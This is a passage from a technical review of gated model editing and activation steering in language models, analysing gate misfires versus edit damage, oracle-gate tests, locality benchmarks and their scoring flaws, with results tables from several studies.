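With r and f fixed, this falls towards zero as p shrinks. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this general problem in predicting rare events. People tend to overlook p. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) quotes a well-known medical version with the same numbers. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time, so a person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to network intrusion detection software in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. For the gate in the example, misfires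 would outnumber hits until f fell to about 0.1%.

The misfire rate on ordinary traffic may be below 5%, because gates misfire mostly on near negatives and most queries resemble no stored edit. But even RILKE's router, which rejected more than 98% of unrelated exam questions, could misfire almost 20,000 times on 999,000 such queries. A developer who knows that p is small can make the gate stricter, as Fereidouni and colleagues suggest for GAPS.

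The table shows what different repairs would do to the example.

| Repair | In-scope success | Out-of-scope damage | Damaged answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 3.0% | 29,970 |
| Halve the misfire rate f | 93.1% | 1.5% | 14,985 |
| Halve the damage per misfire d | 93.1% | 1.5% | 14,985 |
| Make the gate perfect | 98.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Make the edit harmless out of scope | 93.1% | 0% | 0 |

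Halving f reduces damage exactly as much as halving d, so one can't tell from the 3% total which of them is too high. Misfires and damage have to be counted separately. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) does this for a system that applies an expert's correction to every related entry in a knowledge base, using a language model to rewrite the affected descriptions. The retrieval step wrongly fetched 139 entries because one drug's name appeared inside another's, as "tretinoin" does in "isotretinoin". The language model then rewrote 115 of them, so d was about 0.83. All 139 came from just six of 159 edits, which suggests that better name matching would fix most of the problem. But the later step could also have skipped the irrelevant entries, and it did so for only one of the six edits.

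### Supplying the true label

In the oracle-gate test, one keeps the edit, replaces the gate's decision with the true label, and measures the change. Using the true label sets r to 1 and f to 0 in the accounting.

On in-scope inputs, success rises to s, or 98% in the example. The gain is

(1 − r)(s − b)

which here is 4.9 points. The gate was responsible for those, and the 2% of failures that remain belong to the edit, because the gate was right every time. (This s has to cover all in-scope inputs, including those that the original gate missed.)

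The oracle keeps the gate shut on out-of-scope inputs, and a shut hard gate returns the base model by construction, so damage falls to zero whatever the values of f and d. The gain equals f·d, which the experimenter already knew from comparing the edited model with the base model. The test therefore gives no new information about out-of-scope behaviour, however large the gain.

More elaborate ways of dividing the credit don't help. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which replaces the components of a modular investment system with oracles, summarises some of its results with Shapley values, which average the gain from each repair over every possible order of repairs. For out-of-scope damage, whichever repair comes first removes all of it and the other removes nothing. The gate and the edit therefore each get half the blame, regardless of how often the gate misfires or how much harm each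 misfire does.

For in-scope inputs, by contrast, two repairs may achieve far more together than separately. If r = 0.5, s = 0.1 and b = 0, success is 5%. A perfect gate alone raises it to 10% and a perfect edit alone to 50%, but both together raise it to 100%. An experimenter who tried only the oracle gate would see a gain of 5 percentage points and might conclude that the gate was fine, although it misses half the inputs. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* therefore treats a component as a bottleneck if putting an oracle in its place recovers lost performance, but treats the test as inconclusive if nothing is recovered, because a later component that ignores its input can hide an earlier repair.

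It helps to test each component in turn by replacing it with a perfect version. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) describes a question-answering system that uses a router to choose how to search and a selector to pick a useful sentence for the search. A perfect router would have added 4.6 points and perfect sentence labels only 0.2, so the router was the better component to improve. For a knowledge editor, a perfect edit would return the target answer. If b is 0, in-scope success would then equal r, which is already available from a log of the gate's decisions.

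Such a log also lets one sort failures individually, as *HyperPatch* (2026) does for an editor that stores facts in a graph. In one failure, the new fact was in the graph but the retriever fetched an unrelated one. In another, the retriever found the right fact but the language model still reasoned to a wrong answer. The paper attributes both failures to the surrounding system rather than to its editing method. In the terms used here, the first is a miss by the router, and the second is a failure of the edit if "the edit" includes the model's use of the retrieved fact.

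If a soft gate usually applies 80% of the edit and the oracle applies 100%, some of the oracle's in-scope gain may come from the stronger edit and not from a better decision. Setting the oracle's "on" value to the original gate's average strength would separate these two effects.

### The test on six models

Hinkley and Najafirad ran the oracle-gate test on six instruction-tuned models. They report a "keep-side" score, the sum of two percentages that measure how well the model's behaviour is preserved on prompts the edit should leave alone. The score rose on every model, by 4.6 to 50.7 points out of a possible 200, with a median of 12.9. They conclude that the learned gate's selectivity was the main observed bottleneck.

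Their own caveats limit that conclusion. The oracle switches the edit off on out-of-scope prompts by construction, so they expected some of the improvement. They also note that the test can't show whether the edit would be harmless if a gate applied it there by mistake. One of the two out-of-scope sets was small. Their sign test gives six gains out of six a probability of about 0.016 if gains and losses are equally likely, but this adds little evidence because returning to the base model was almost bound to raise the score.

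The in-scope results are more informative. Failures there almost disappeared with the oracle gate, so the edit was strong enough on these prompts and most of the earlier failures came from the gate. Simple steering directions, by contrast, stayed weak on target on the main model even with an oracle gate. A steering direction without a gate already acts on every in-scope prompt, so r is 1 and a perfect gate can't increase it. The weakness must therefore come from the edit. On one smaller model, however, a simple direction worked well with an oracle gate.

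### How far a real gate could close the gap

An oracle has information that no real gate has. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes this point about systems that route each question to one of several language models. A gap between the router and the oracle shows that some model in the pool had the right answer, but not that any rule could have identified that model in advance. A failed router doesn't prove that no such rule exists, since a better signal might exist.

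In practice, such gaps can be hard to close. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that many level off at a similar accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data and larger encoders brought only modest gains, probably because the routers have to predict which model will succeed before any model has answered the question. Gating an edit is easier, because the scope of an edit depends on the question and not on whether a model will answer it correctly. But a gate that uses activations will still confuse prompts whose activations overlap, however well the oracle performs.

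Even choosing by the true label may not give the best result when there are several adapters. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 48 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, each trained on one task. Its method passes the query through every adapter and favours those whose output points in the same direction as it did for their own training examples. The tests included an oracle that used the adapter trained on the query's own task.

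| Choice of adapter | Average score | Coreference score |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 58.2 | 53.0 |
| Trained retriever | 52.1 | 60.0 |
| LoRAWeaver | 50.2 | 63.0 |
| LoRAWeaver, own-task adapter withheld | 47.7 | 64.0 |

On average the oracle was well ahead, but it came last on coreference, which means working out what a word such as "she" refers to. LoRAWeaver did slightly better on coreference when it couldn't use the adapter for the task. The benchmark has only about 50 questions per task, so scores for one kind of task are noisy. But *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on the same collection of tasks, with a router that reached 101.2% of the oracle's performance overall. Both methods can blend several adapters while the oracle uses one, which may explain part of the advantage.

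An "oracle" of this kind is therefore not an upper limit. This can also happen with an on/off gate. If the base model answers an in-scope question correctly and the edit makes the answer wrong, leaving the edit off is the wrong decision but gives the right answer. A true upper limit requires trying every option and keeping the best, as Singh does with INLAY's oracle router, but that no longer tests whether the gate recognises scope.

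### Separating misfires from damage

Suppose two editors each damage 3% of out-of-scope answers. Editor A has f = 0.05 and d = 0.6, and editor B has f = 0.30 and d = 0.1. An oracle gate improves both by 3 points. Forcing the gate on for every out-of-scope input instead sets f to 1, so the damage equals d, which is 60% for A and 10% for B. A needs a less harmful edit at least as much as a better gate, while B's gate is plainly poor.

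The error analysis of SERAC is in effect a forced-on test of its counterfactual model, which was right on only 4.2% of near negatives, so d was about 0.96. The classifier misfired on 3.3% of them, so the damage was about 3.2%. On fact-checking, where misfires were far more common, Mitchell and colleagues attribute most of the editor's errors to the classifier's mistakes on near negatives. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) puts more of the blame on the counterfactual model. It argues that this small model can't ignore an edit that the classifier has matched wrongly, whereas a capable language model that reads the edit as text can. Both accounts fit the same total, because damage requires both a misfire and a model that applies the wrongly matched edit.

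Constant steering is also a forced-on test, so the calculation that gave CAST's misfire rate on Hermes 2 Pro works for other models. By that calculation, the gate misfired on about 2.3% of harmless prompts on Qwen 1.5 1.8B and 2.6% on Danube 3. CAST did about half as much damage on Danube 3, but only because the refusal vector was weaker there. These estimates rest on about a dozen harmless prompts or fewer for each model, and they assume the prompts on which the gate misfired were typical.

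That assumption is the main weakness of forcing the gate on everywhere. Real misfires cluster on near negatives, where the edit may do more or less harm than it does on a question about the sky. One can instead record which out-of-scope inputs made the gate fire and measure d on those alone.

The experimenter can also corrupt the gate deliberately, adding misfires at a known rate and plotting the damage against f. The slope of the line is d. If f rises by 20 percentage points, editor A's damage goes from 3% to 15% and editor B's from 3% to 5%. If the line bends, misfires are interacting, as they might when a token-level gate fires several times within one answer.

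*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind on models that listen and speak at the same time. These models tend to miss the first words when a user interrupts. Adding a steering vector at the moment of interruption pushes the model towards listening. In one model, PersonaPlex, this raised the share of correct answers to interrupting questions from 28% to 45%. To simulate a faulty detector, the researchers added the vector at random wrong moments while the model was answering, and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 5. Quality fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent, so an occasional misfire did little harm. This may be because the edit is brief. It worked best over three timesteps, or about a quarter of a second. But a real detector's mistakes wouldn't be random,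 since coughs and background noise might trigger it repeatedly in the same conversation.

Hinkley and Najafirad name a corrupted-router test as the one that could refute their interpretation, but report no result from it.

### Edits that have adapted to their gate

All these tests assume that s and d stay the same when the gate changes, which may not hold if the edit was trained with a particular gate. Suppose training reduced the harm an edit does on the prompts where its gate usually misfires. With f = 0.05 and d = 0.2, damage is 1%. A developer then installs a new gate with f = 0.03, but it misfires on other prompts, where training did not reduce the harm and d is 0.6. Damage rises to 1.8%, even though the new gate misfires less often.

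Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, report a similar result for a customer-service agent made of four language-model calls, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. When they replaced the output of each call with an oracle's, an index of failure fell most for the router, the step that chooses the tool (by 1.02, compared with 0.82 for the planner). But trying to repair the router by adding five worked corrections to its prompt raised the index by 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed it with Llama 4 Scout. The same kind of repair to the rewriting step lowered the index on all three models, though none of those improvements was statistically significant on its own.

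Their explanation is that later steps adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so a partial correction disrupts a combination that had been working. The evidence is thin, because it is a trend across three agents and the measure of adaptation comes from the same interventions as the diagnosis. Other repairs to the router, such as rewriting its instructions or using a stronger model, made almost no difference, though the oracle's output helped a great deal at that step in the two agents where they tried it. An oracle test can therefore find the right bottleneck and still poorly predict the effect of an imperfect repair.

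Hinkley and Najafirad assume that no harmful adaptation occurred and point out that the gains on all six models are consistent with this. But the oracle stops the edit from running on out-of-scope prompts, so those gains would have appeared even if the edit had adapted. A more direct check would be to force the gate on for two matched groups of out-of-scope prompts, one on which the training gate misfired and one that it correctly rejected, and compare the damage. If d is clearly lower in the group where the training gate misfired, the edit has probably adapted to those errors, and swapping in a gate with the same error rates but different mistakes should make the whole system worse.

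## Do locality benchmarks detect a gate's mistakes?

To tell misfires from damage, an experimenter needs out-of-scope questions on which a gate is likely to misfire. Most published locality scores come from a few benchmarks, which differ greatly in how closely their out-of-scope questions resemble the edits.

### What the benchmarks contain

Each row of the table gives one edit and one question whose answer the edit should leave alone.

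| Benchmark | Edit | Out-of-scope question | What it shares with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Watts Humphrey attended the Illinois Institute of Technology | When was the clock tower built in London? | Nothing |
| CounterFact | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English (it was French) | What is the mother tongue of some other French speaker? | Relation and old answer |
| MQuAKE | Carl Sagan works for the BBC | None | – |
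| RippleEdits | Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria | What is his mother's name? | Subject |
| UniEdit | Dou Rong's posthumous name was Dai | Who was Dou Rong's sibling? | Subject |

zsRE tests whether an edit carries over to a rewording of the same question. Its usual locality questions are unrelated trivia. The one about the clock tower comes from Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, who borrowed zsRE's locality set for a benchmark of their own.

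CounterFact's locality prompts each name another subject for which the old answer is true. They are near negatives, but of one kind only.

MQuAKE contains questions that take several steps to answer. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes them as questions whose answers should change because of the edit. After the Sagan edit, one such question might be "In which city is Sagan's employer headquartered?" MQuAKE has no locality questions, so Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, made their own by pairing edits with questions from other cases.

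RippleEdits tests both the consequences of an edit and facts about the same subject that the edit should leave unchanged. The DiCaprio edit, from the tests by He and colleagues, has the same form. Same-subject questions are harder for a gate than random ones, so *ALOE* (2026), an editor with a trained gate, includes them in its training data.

UniEdit (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the widest range of near negatives. It draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. Each of its 311,142 entries, which cover 25 fields, has an edit, a question that the edit should affect and an out-of-scope question that it shouldn't. To write the out-of-scope question, a program picks the edit's subject, relation, object or a random entity, with equal chances, and builds a chain of facts from there. Most out-of-scope questions therefore share something with the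 edit. For example, one edit states that the 1891 Nōbi earthquake caused Japan's Neodani Fault, and the out-of-scope question is about the earthquake's coordinates.

Chen and colleagues expected longer chains to make the out-of-scope questions harder, but they generally didn't. They attribute this to complex sentences overlapping less with the edit. Questions that shared both the relation and the object were an exception, which fits that explanation.

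### An oracle router that gains nothing

Singh measured the most that any gate could gain on such benchmarks. This meant running every action a gate might choose on every query, and INLAY is an editor simple enough to make that practical. The base model stays frozen, and each row in INLAY's table of edits holds a key and the tokens of the new answer. The key is an embedding of the question from a sentence encoder, a separate network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. If the query's embedding is close enough to a key, the gate opens and INLAY plays back the stored answer. At step t it changes the model's score for each possible next token w to

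score′(w) = score(w) + g(x) · b · [w = yₜ]

Here yₜ is token number t of the stored answer, the bracket is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the bias b is large enough to give that token the highest score. If the model splits "Andy Burnham" into "Andy", "Burn" and "ham", INLAY raises the score of each in turn without changing the scores of other tokens. This makes the model output the stored answer but doesn't enable it to reason from that answer.

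The experiment used 1,689 queries from CounterFact, WikiUpdate (a collection of updated facts) and the counterfactual version of MQuAKE. In each dataset, the new fact came as a clean statement, a passage of prose, or facts that software had extracted from prose. Singh tried three actions on every query: reciting the stored answer, having the model reason over the retrieved evidence, and abstaining, which leaves the base model to answer unaided. An oracle router then used the known results to pick the best action for each query. Singh compared this router with one line of code that recites the answer where the format allows and otherwise has the model reason over the evidence.

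The two had identical scores in all nine cells, so each figure in the table stands for both.

| Dataset | Clean statement | Prose | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1.0000 | 0.9040 | 0.8400 |
| WikiUpdate | 0.9960 | 0.4280 | 0.4800 |
| MQuAKE | 1.0000 | 0.8095 | 0.8571 |

Both scored 0.7874 over all the queries. Abstaining gave the right answer 19 times, but each time another action did too. Better routing couldn't have fixed the remaining errors either. On WikiUpdate's prose, for example, 57% of queries failed whichever action the system took.

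Every query asked for the answer after the edit, and an unedited base model gives the answer from before it, so a gate that stays shut can only lose points. INLAY's fixed gate had lowered its score on MQuAKE by up to 15.87 points. A trained router recovered about as much in two of the cells, but Singh concluded that it had only learned to behave like the one-line rule.

To create the missing case, Singh then removed the query's own edit from the table for a random half of the queries, which made abstaining the right decision for them. The oracle's advantage rose from zero to 0.0420 (4.2 points). It was 0.0785 on the queries whose edit was removed and 0.0025 on the others.

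Abstaining was now the only successful action on 52 queries, which is surprisingly few given that it was the right decision on roughly 845. An abstention probably earned credit only if the base model's answer matched the expected one. If so, the 4.2 points depend on the base model's accuracy as well as on the value of a good gate. Singh describes the test as a synthetic proxy that shows the mechanism but doesn't estimate how much routing helps in practice.

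### Locality prompts do catch some misfires

Singh concludes that current benchmarks "cannot measure this decision at all". That is true of the 1,689 queries in the experiment, but CounterFact and zsRE also have separate locality prompts, which it did not use.

Singh's own results on those prompts show a gate making mistakes. INLAY's locality on CounterFact was 0.826 on GPT-J-6B, 0.823 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.826 on Mistral-7B. Since INLAY's output is identical to the base model's when its gate is shut, misfires must account for the entire 17 to 18 point shortfall from perfect locality. The similar scores across the three models are further evidence that the gate is responsible, because its sentence encoder produces much the same decisions whichever model it is attached to. In Zhang and Huang's comparison, other routers correctly left alone between 49% and 98.5% of these prompts.

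On zsRE, INLAY's locality was 1.00 on all three models. The unrelated questions did not reveal a weakness that CounterFact's near negatives found in the same editor. But in the version of zsRE that Zhang and Huang used, the locality prompts often share the edit's subject, and He and colleagues also tested near negatives. A zsRE locality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it covers.

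Even in MQuAKE, a gate must sometimes abstain, though only on steps within a question. Of 354 groups of questions, 277 involve just one edited fact in a chain of two or three, so the other steps need the base model's knowledge. Singh's first program for these chains gave up whenever it found no matching edit, and answered 5.0% of questions correctly. When it instead abstained on those steps and let the base model handle them, it answered 47.5% correctly. However, the benchmark records only the final answer.

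Singh's claim holds in a narrower form. Questions about edited facts can't test whether a gate rejects the queries it should, and MQuAKE contains only questions of this kind. The usual zsRE locality questions are too easy to reveal much. CounterFact's locality prompts can detect a gate that confuses one person with another, but the prompts for the edit about Danielle Darrieux never ask about her, so a gate that fired on every mention of her would pass. Singh also cleared INLAY's memory before each edit in the main CounterFact and zsRE tests, so the gate never had to choose between edits. Singh accepts that RippleEdits contains partial negatives, and INLAY preserved other facts worst on that benchmark.

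### Scores that miss a changed answer

A well-chosen question reveals a misfire only if the scoring detects the change in the model's answer. Ren and colleagues define locality by comparing the edited model with the base model, but many tests compare the edited model's answer with one supplied by the dataset. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects the scores.

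The usual zsRE score relies on *teacher forcing*. The tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and counts how often the model predicts the next token. A model that has just read "Massachusetts" may well predict "Institute of Technology" without using the question. When an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions on its own, its answers agreed with the dataset on only about a third. On the other two thirds, it still got 37.6% of the tokens right under teacher forcing.

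CounterFact's usual score counts a locality prompt as preserved if the old answer is more probable than the edit's new one. If a misfire makes the model output something other than these two answers, the prompt can still count as preserved.

Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, varying the penalty that protects other knowledge over a 10,000-fold range. As the penalty weakened, the edits disturbed more of the model. The table compares the usual scores with a direct measure, the share of locality prompts on which the edited model's most probable next token matched the base model's.

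| Model | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same next token | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, same next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| Strongest penalty | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| Standard penalty | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| Weakest penalty | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On zsRE, the edited models scored higher than the unedited one even as their behaviour kept moving further from it. The direct measure of this change is also incomplete, because it covers only the first token of the answer, but it is much closer to what locality is supposed to mean.

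MEMIT has no gate, but the same study included WISE, which has one. On zsRE's locality questions, WISE changed the most probable next token 46.9% of the time. These changes should all be misfires, because WISE uses the original weights when its gate is shut. The usual teacher-forced locality score did not detect them. It was 39.3 for WISE, slightly above the unedited model's 38.6. The misfire rate may not be typical, because WISE barely worked in this test, scoring only 40.6% on the edited prompts, compared with 38.1% before editing.

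### A gate that never fires

In the earlier accounting, out-of-scope damage is f·d, so locality is

1 − f·d

A gate that never fires has f = 0 and therefore perfect locality. Singh's results for GRACE with GPT-J-6B on CounterFact seem to be an example.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| GRACE | 0.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| INLAY | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.826 |

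Ranked by locality alone, GRACE ties with doing nothing and beats INLAY. Singh got the same pattern on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The zero on edited prompts is hard to reconcile with other reports, though. He et al. measured GRACE's reliability at over 90% on two Llama models, and Chen et al. measured it at over 99% on three models, including GPT-J-6B. Singh attributes the zero to a gate that rarely fires on reworded prompts, but that wouldn't explain failure on the edited prompts themselves.

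Experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much the test set-up can matter. They edited Llama-3-8B one fact at a time and varied how they posed the question and scored the answer. These are GRACE's reliability scores on 3,000 questions.

| How the model answers | Question alone | Question after a task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.998 | 0.412 |
| Free generation, cut off at the length of the right answer | 0.996 | 0.036 |
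| Free generation until the model stops | 0.301 | 0.000 |

The table shows two different failures. Across each row, the only change is an instruction added before the question, which presumably moves the activation too far from the stored key for the gate to fire. ROME, which has no gate, fell only from 0.985 to 0.930 in the first row. Down the first column, the fault is in the edit. The gate evidently fires, because the right answer appears, but the model often continues and adds repetition or errors. Yang and colleagues give the example of an edited model that names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first physics laureate and then keeps repeating his name.

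Free generation also exposes mistakes that teacher forcing hides, because an early wrong token affects everything generated after it. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as one reason editors often do well under teacher forcing and much worse without it.

Generating extra text after the answer can't explain Singh's zero, because the scoring there accepts any output that contains the right answer, but a difference in how the test presents the prompt could. On zsRE, the unedited GPT-J-6B scored 0.225 on the edited questions, and the same model with GRACE scored 0.013. A gate that stayed shut would have left the score at 0.225, so either GRACE fired and made the answers worse or the two rows were scored differently. The zero is therefore weak evidence about GRACE, and probably reflects the test harness at least in part.

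Locality is a weak measure even without that result. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, GRACE answered only about 2% of edited questions correctly under realistic conditions, yet its locality was 1.000 on all three models they tested.

Averaging locality with reliability and generality can still hide a gate's failure to open. On UniEdit with Llama-3.1-8B, the unedited model averages 65.2 across the three measures because it gets full marks for locality and some credit for facts it already knew. ROME averages 74.1 and GRACE 83.9, but GRACE's generality of 51.9 is almost the same as the unedited model's 51.8, which suggests that its gate opened for the edited prompts and few others. Singh uses the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so GRACE scores zero on CounterFact.

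The hit rate minus the misfire rate, r − f, is a more direct summary of the gate itself. It is zero for a gate that never fires and for one that always fires. Computing it requires a log of the gate's decisions, which answer-based benchmarks don't collect.

### Negated prompts

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the locality study, argues that benchmarks also lack negative examples for in-scope prompts. The researchers edited a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", then gave it the same prompt ending in "is not". The model should have completed this with anything but "English", but it often said "English" anyway.

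They tested nine editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, AdaEdit, EMMET, NAMET, PMET, PRUNE, RECT and MEMIT-LTI. All of them find where in the network a fact seems to be stored and rewrite the weights there. Each made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100. The researchers also reversed the test by installing the negated statement ("is *not* English") and using the plain prompt. Finally, they asked the edited model whether the new fact was true or false. The table gives the range of percentages across the nine editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three columns show how often the model produced the edit's answer, which is correct only in the first column.

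| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt | Judges the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 | 46–77 |
| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 | 60–71 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 | 16–34 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 | 46–66 |

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The results on the first three support this, but on WikiCounterfact the edited models rarely gave the edit's answer to a negated prompt. The WikiCounterfact figure rises to 76–81% under a looser score, which counts every case where the new answer is more probable than the old one. The edit still raised the probability of its answer, but usually not enough for the model to give it.

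Much of the problem arises because these editors tie the new answer to the activation at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". The model reads from left to right, so this activation and the edit are the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, and only later processing can take the "not" into account. The base model may also contribute, but the tables don't show how often an unedited model ignores "not" in prompts about facts it learned in training.

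These failures come mainly from the edit's content, even though they look like misfires. A negated prompt is in scope by Mitchell and colleagues' definition because the edit changes which completions are true. "English" becomes false and "French" becomes true. Suppose an oracle gate controls an edit that always outputs "English". If the gate opens, the output is "English", which is now wrong. If it stays shut, the model still treats French as Darrieux's mother tongue and might well output "English" as an example of a language that wasn't her mother tongue. Neither opening nor closing the gate fixes this, so the edit has to supply a fact that the model can combine with the rest of the prompt. The true-or-false test requires the same ability.

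The experiment doesn't show how gated editors would perform, because Liu and colleagues excluded methods that store edits in an external memory or in extra modules, including GRACE, SERAC and WISE. These methods could produce quite different results. GRACE takes its key from the last token of the prompt, which is "not" in the negated version, so its gate might not activate. SERAC's counterfactual model processes the edit and the whole query together, so it could in principle account for the negation if its training had included negated prompts.

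## What happens when one component is replaced and the other held fixed?

An oracle gate shows how much a perfect decision would help, but nobody can deploy one. A more practical experiment swaps one working gate or edit for another and keeps the rest of the system the same. Four papers from 2026 make this kind of comparison, three for activation steering and one for fact editing.

### One gate in front of four steering methods

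Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, built a gate that fits in front of an existing steering method, and tried it on four. All four push Llama-3.1-8B towards truthful answers. They learn from right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, but they move the activation in different ways:

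- CAA adds an ordinary steering vector.
- SphericalSteer rotates the activation towards that same direction and keeps its length.
- ODESteer takes several small steps and recomputes the direction at each one.
- COBRAS, the team's own method, also takes several steps. It pulls the activation towards stored activations from right answers and pushes it away from those from wrong answers, again keeping its length.

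The gate measures how far a new prompt lies from the wrong answers in the training data:

g(x) = 1 / [1 + (ρ(x) / ρ_ref)²⁰⁰]

Here x is the activation of the prompt's last token, and ρ(x) is the angle between x and its 32nd-nearest neighbour among the stored wrong-answer activations. The reference value ρ_ref is the 98th percentile of the same angle computed for every stored activation. The gate is 0.5 when ρ(x) equals ρ_ref. Because the exponent is large, the gate rises to 0.88 when ρ(x) is 1% smaller and falls to 0.12 when it is 1% larger, so this soft gate behaves almost like a hard one.

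The system computes g once per prompt and keeps it for the whole answer. If a steering method turns h into h̃, the gated output is h + g(x) · (h̃ − h), which is the common form with e = h̃ − h. (For COBRAS, the gate shortens the steps instead.)

The table gives the results in per cent. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and neither it nor MMLU is about misconceptions. Without steering, Llama scores 43.0% on TruthfulQA, 48.7% on GSM8K and 61.6% on MMLU.

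| Steering method | TruthfulQA, ungated | TruthfulQA, gated | GSM8K, ungated | GSM8K, gated | MMLU, ungated | MMLU, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 58.2 | 20.4 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 61.7 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 63.6 | 1.3 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 61.6 |

When each edit acts on every prompt (the ungated columns), the loss on GSM8K ranges from 28 points for ODESteer to 48 for SphericalSteer. With the gate, all four methods score within 1.4 points of the unsteered model, which is about one standard error on a test of 1,319 problems. The gate lowers TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points relative to ungated steering, because it weakens steering on some of the questions the methods were built for. Each method keeps between 78% and 91% of its gain.

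The gated columns compare different edits behind the same gate. Edits that did very different amounts of damage on the maths problems without the gate do almost none with it. On TruthfulQA, where the gate is mostly open, the choice of edit still matters, and scores range from 58.2 to 63.6.

### Prompt format, nearby questions and a sensitive threshold

This gate's task was easy because the GSM8K and MMLU prompts each began with five worked examples, while the TruthfulQA prompts had none. The gate reads the activation of the last prompt token, which could reflect the prompt's layout as much as its topic. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that both probably contribute.

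They also tried two sets of factual questions in the same format as TruthfulQA: Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google, and TriviaQA. For these they report a different gate, the *support gate* that belongs to COBRAS. It gives each prompt a score u, which is high when the prompt lies far from the stored activations for both right and wrong answers. It then finds r, the share of TruthfulQA reference prompts with a lower score, and sets

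g = min[1, (1 − r) / (1 − p)]

With p = 0.7, the gate is fully open up to the 70th percentile of the reference prompts, half open at the 85th, and shut for a prompt that scores above all of them. It should therefore average about 85% open on TruthfulQA itself, which matches the measured average. The table shows how well u separated the other prompts from TruthfulQA and how much steering they still received.

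| Test set | Format | AUROC, Llama | Average gate, Llama | AUROC, Mistral-7B | Average gate, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | As TruthfulQA | 83.8% | 49.9% | 94.9% | 15.9% |
| TriviaQA | As TruthfulQA | 89.9% | 30.5% | 91.7% | 25.1% |
| GSM8K | Five examples | 97.8% | 7.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | Five examples | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | under 0.1% |

On Llama, the average question from Natural Questions still got half of the steering. Accuracy fell only slightly at this setting, from 67.1% to 65.6%, but it dropped to 60.3% at p = 0.9. This may not be a gating error, though, because a truthfulness edit arguably should cover ordinary factual questions. If it should, the lost accuracy comes from a flaw in the edit; otherwise, the gate opened when it should have stayed closed. The training data define the edit's scope only by example, so the experiment can't determine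 which explanation is correct.

The nearest-neighbour gate is also very sensitive to the percentile τ that sets ρ_ref. The next table shows results for COBRAS on two models as τ varies, using a single random seed.

| τ | TruthfulQA, Llama | GSM8K, Llama | TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43.0 | 48.7 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.90 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
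| 0.95 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| 0.98 | 65.5 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 0.995 | 69.2 | 11.6 | 59.5 | 36.4 |

Raising τ from 0.98 to 0.995 on Llama gains 3.7 points on TruthfulQA but loses 35.9 on GSM8K. On Mistral-7B, 0.98 is much too strict. The method gains only about 6 points with the gate at that setting, compared with about 28 without a gate, and 0.995 recovers most of that gain without lowering the GSM8K score. Using either model's better setting on the other would therefore give a poor result.

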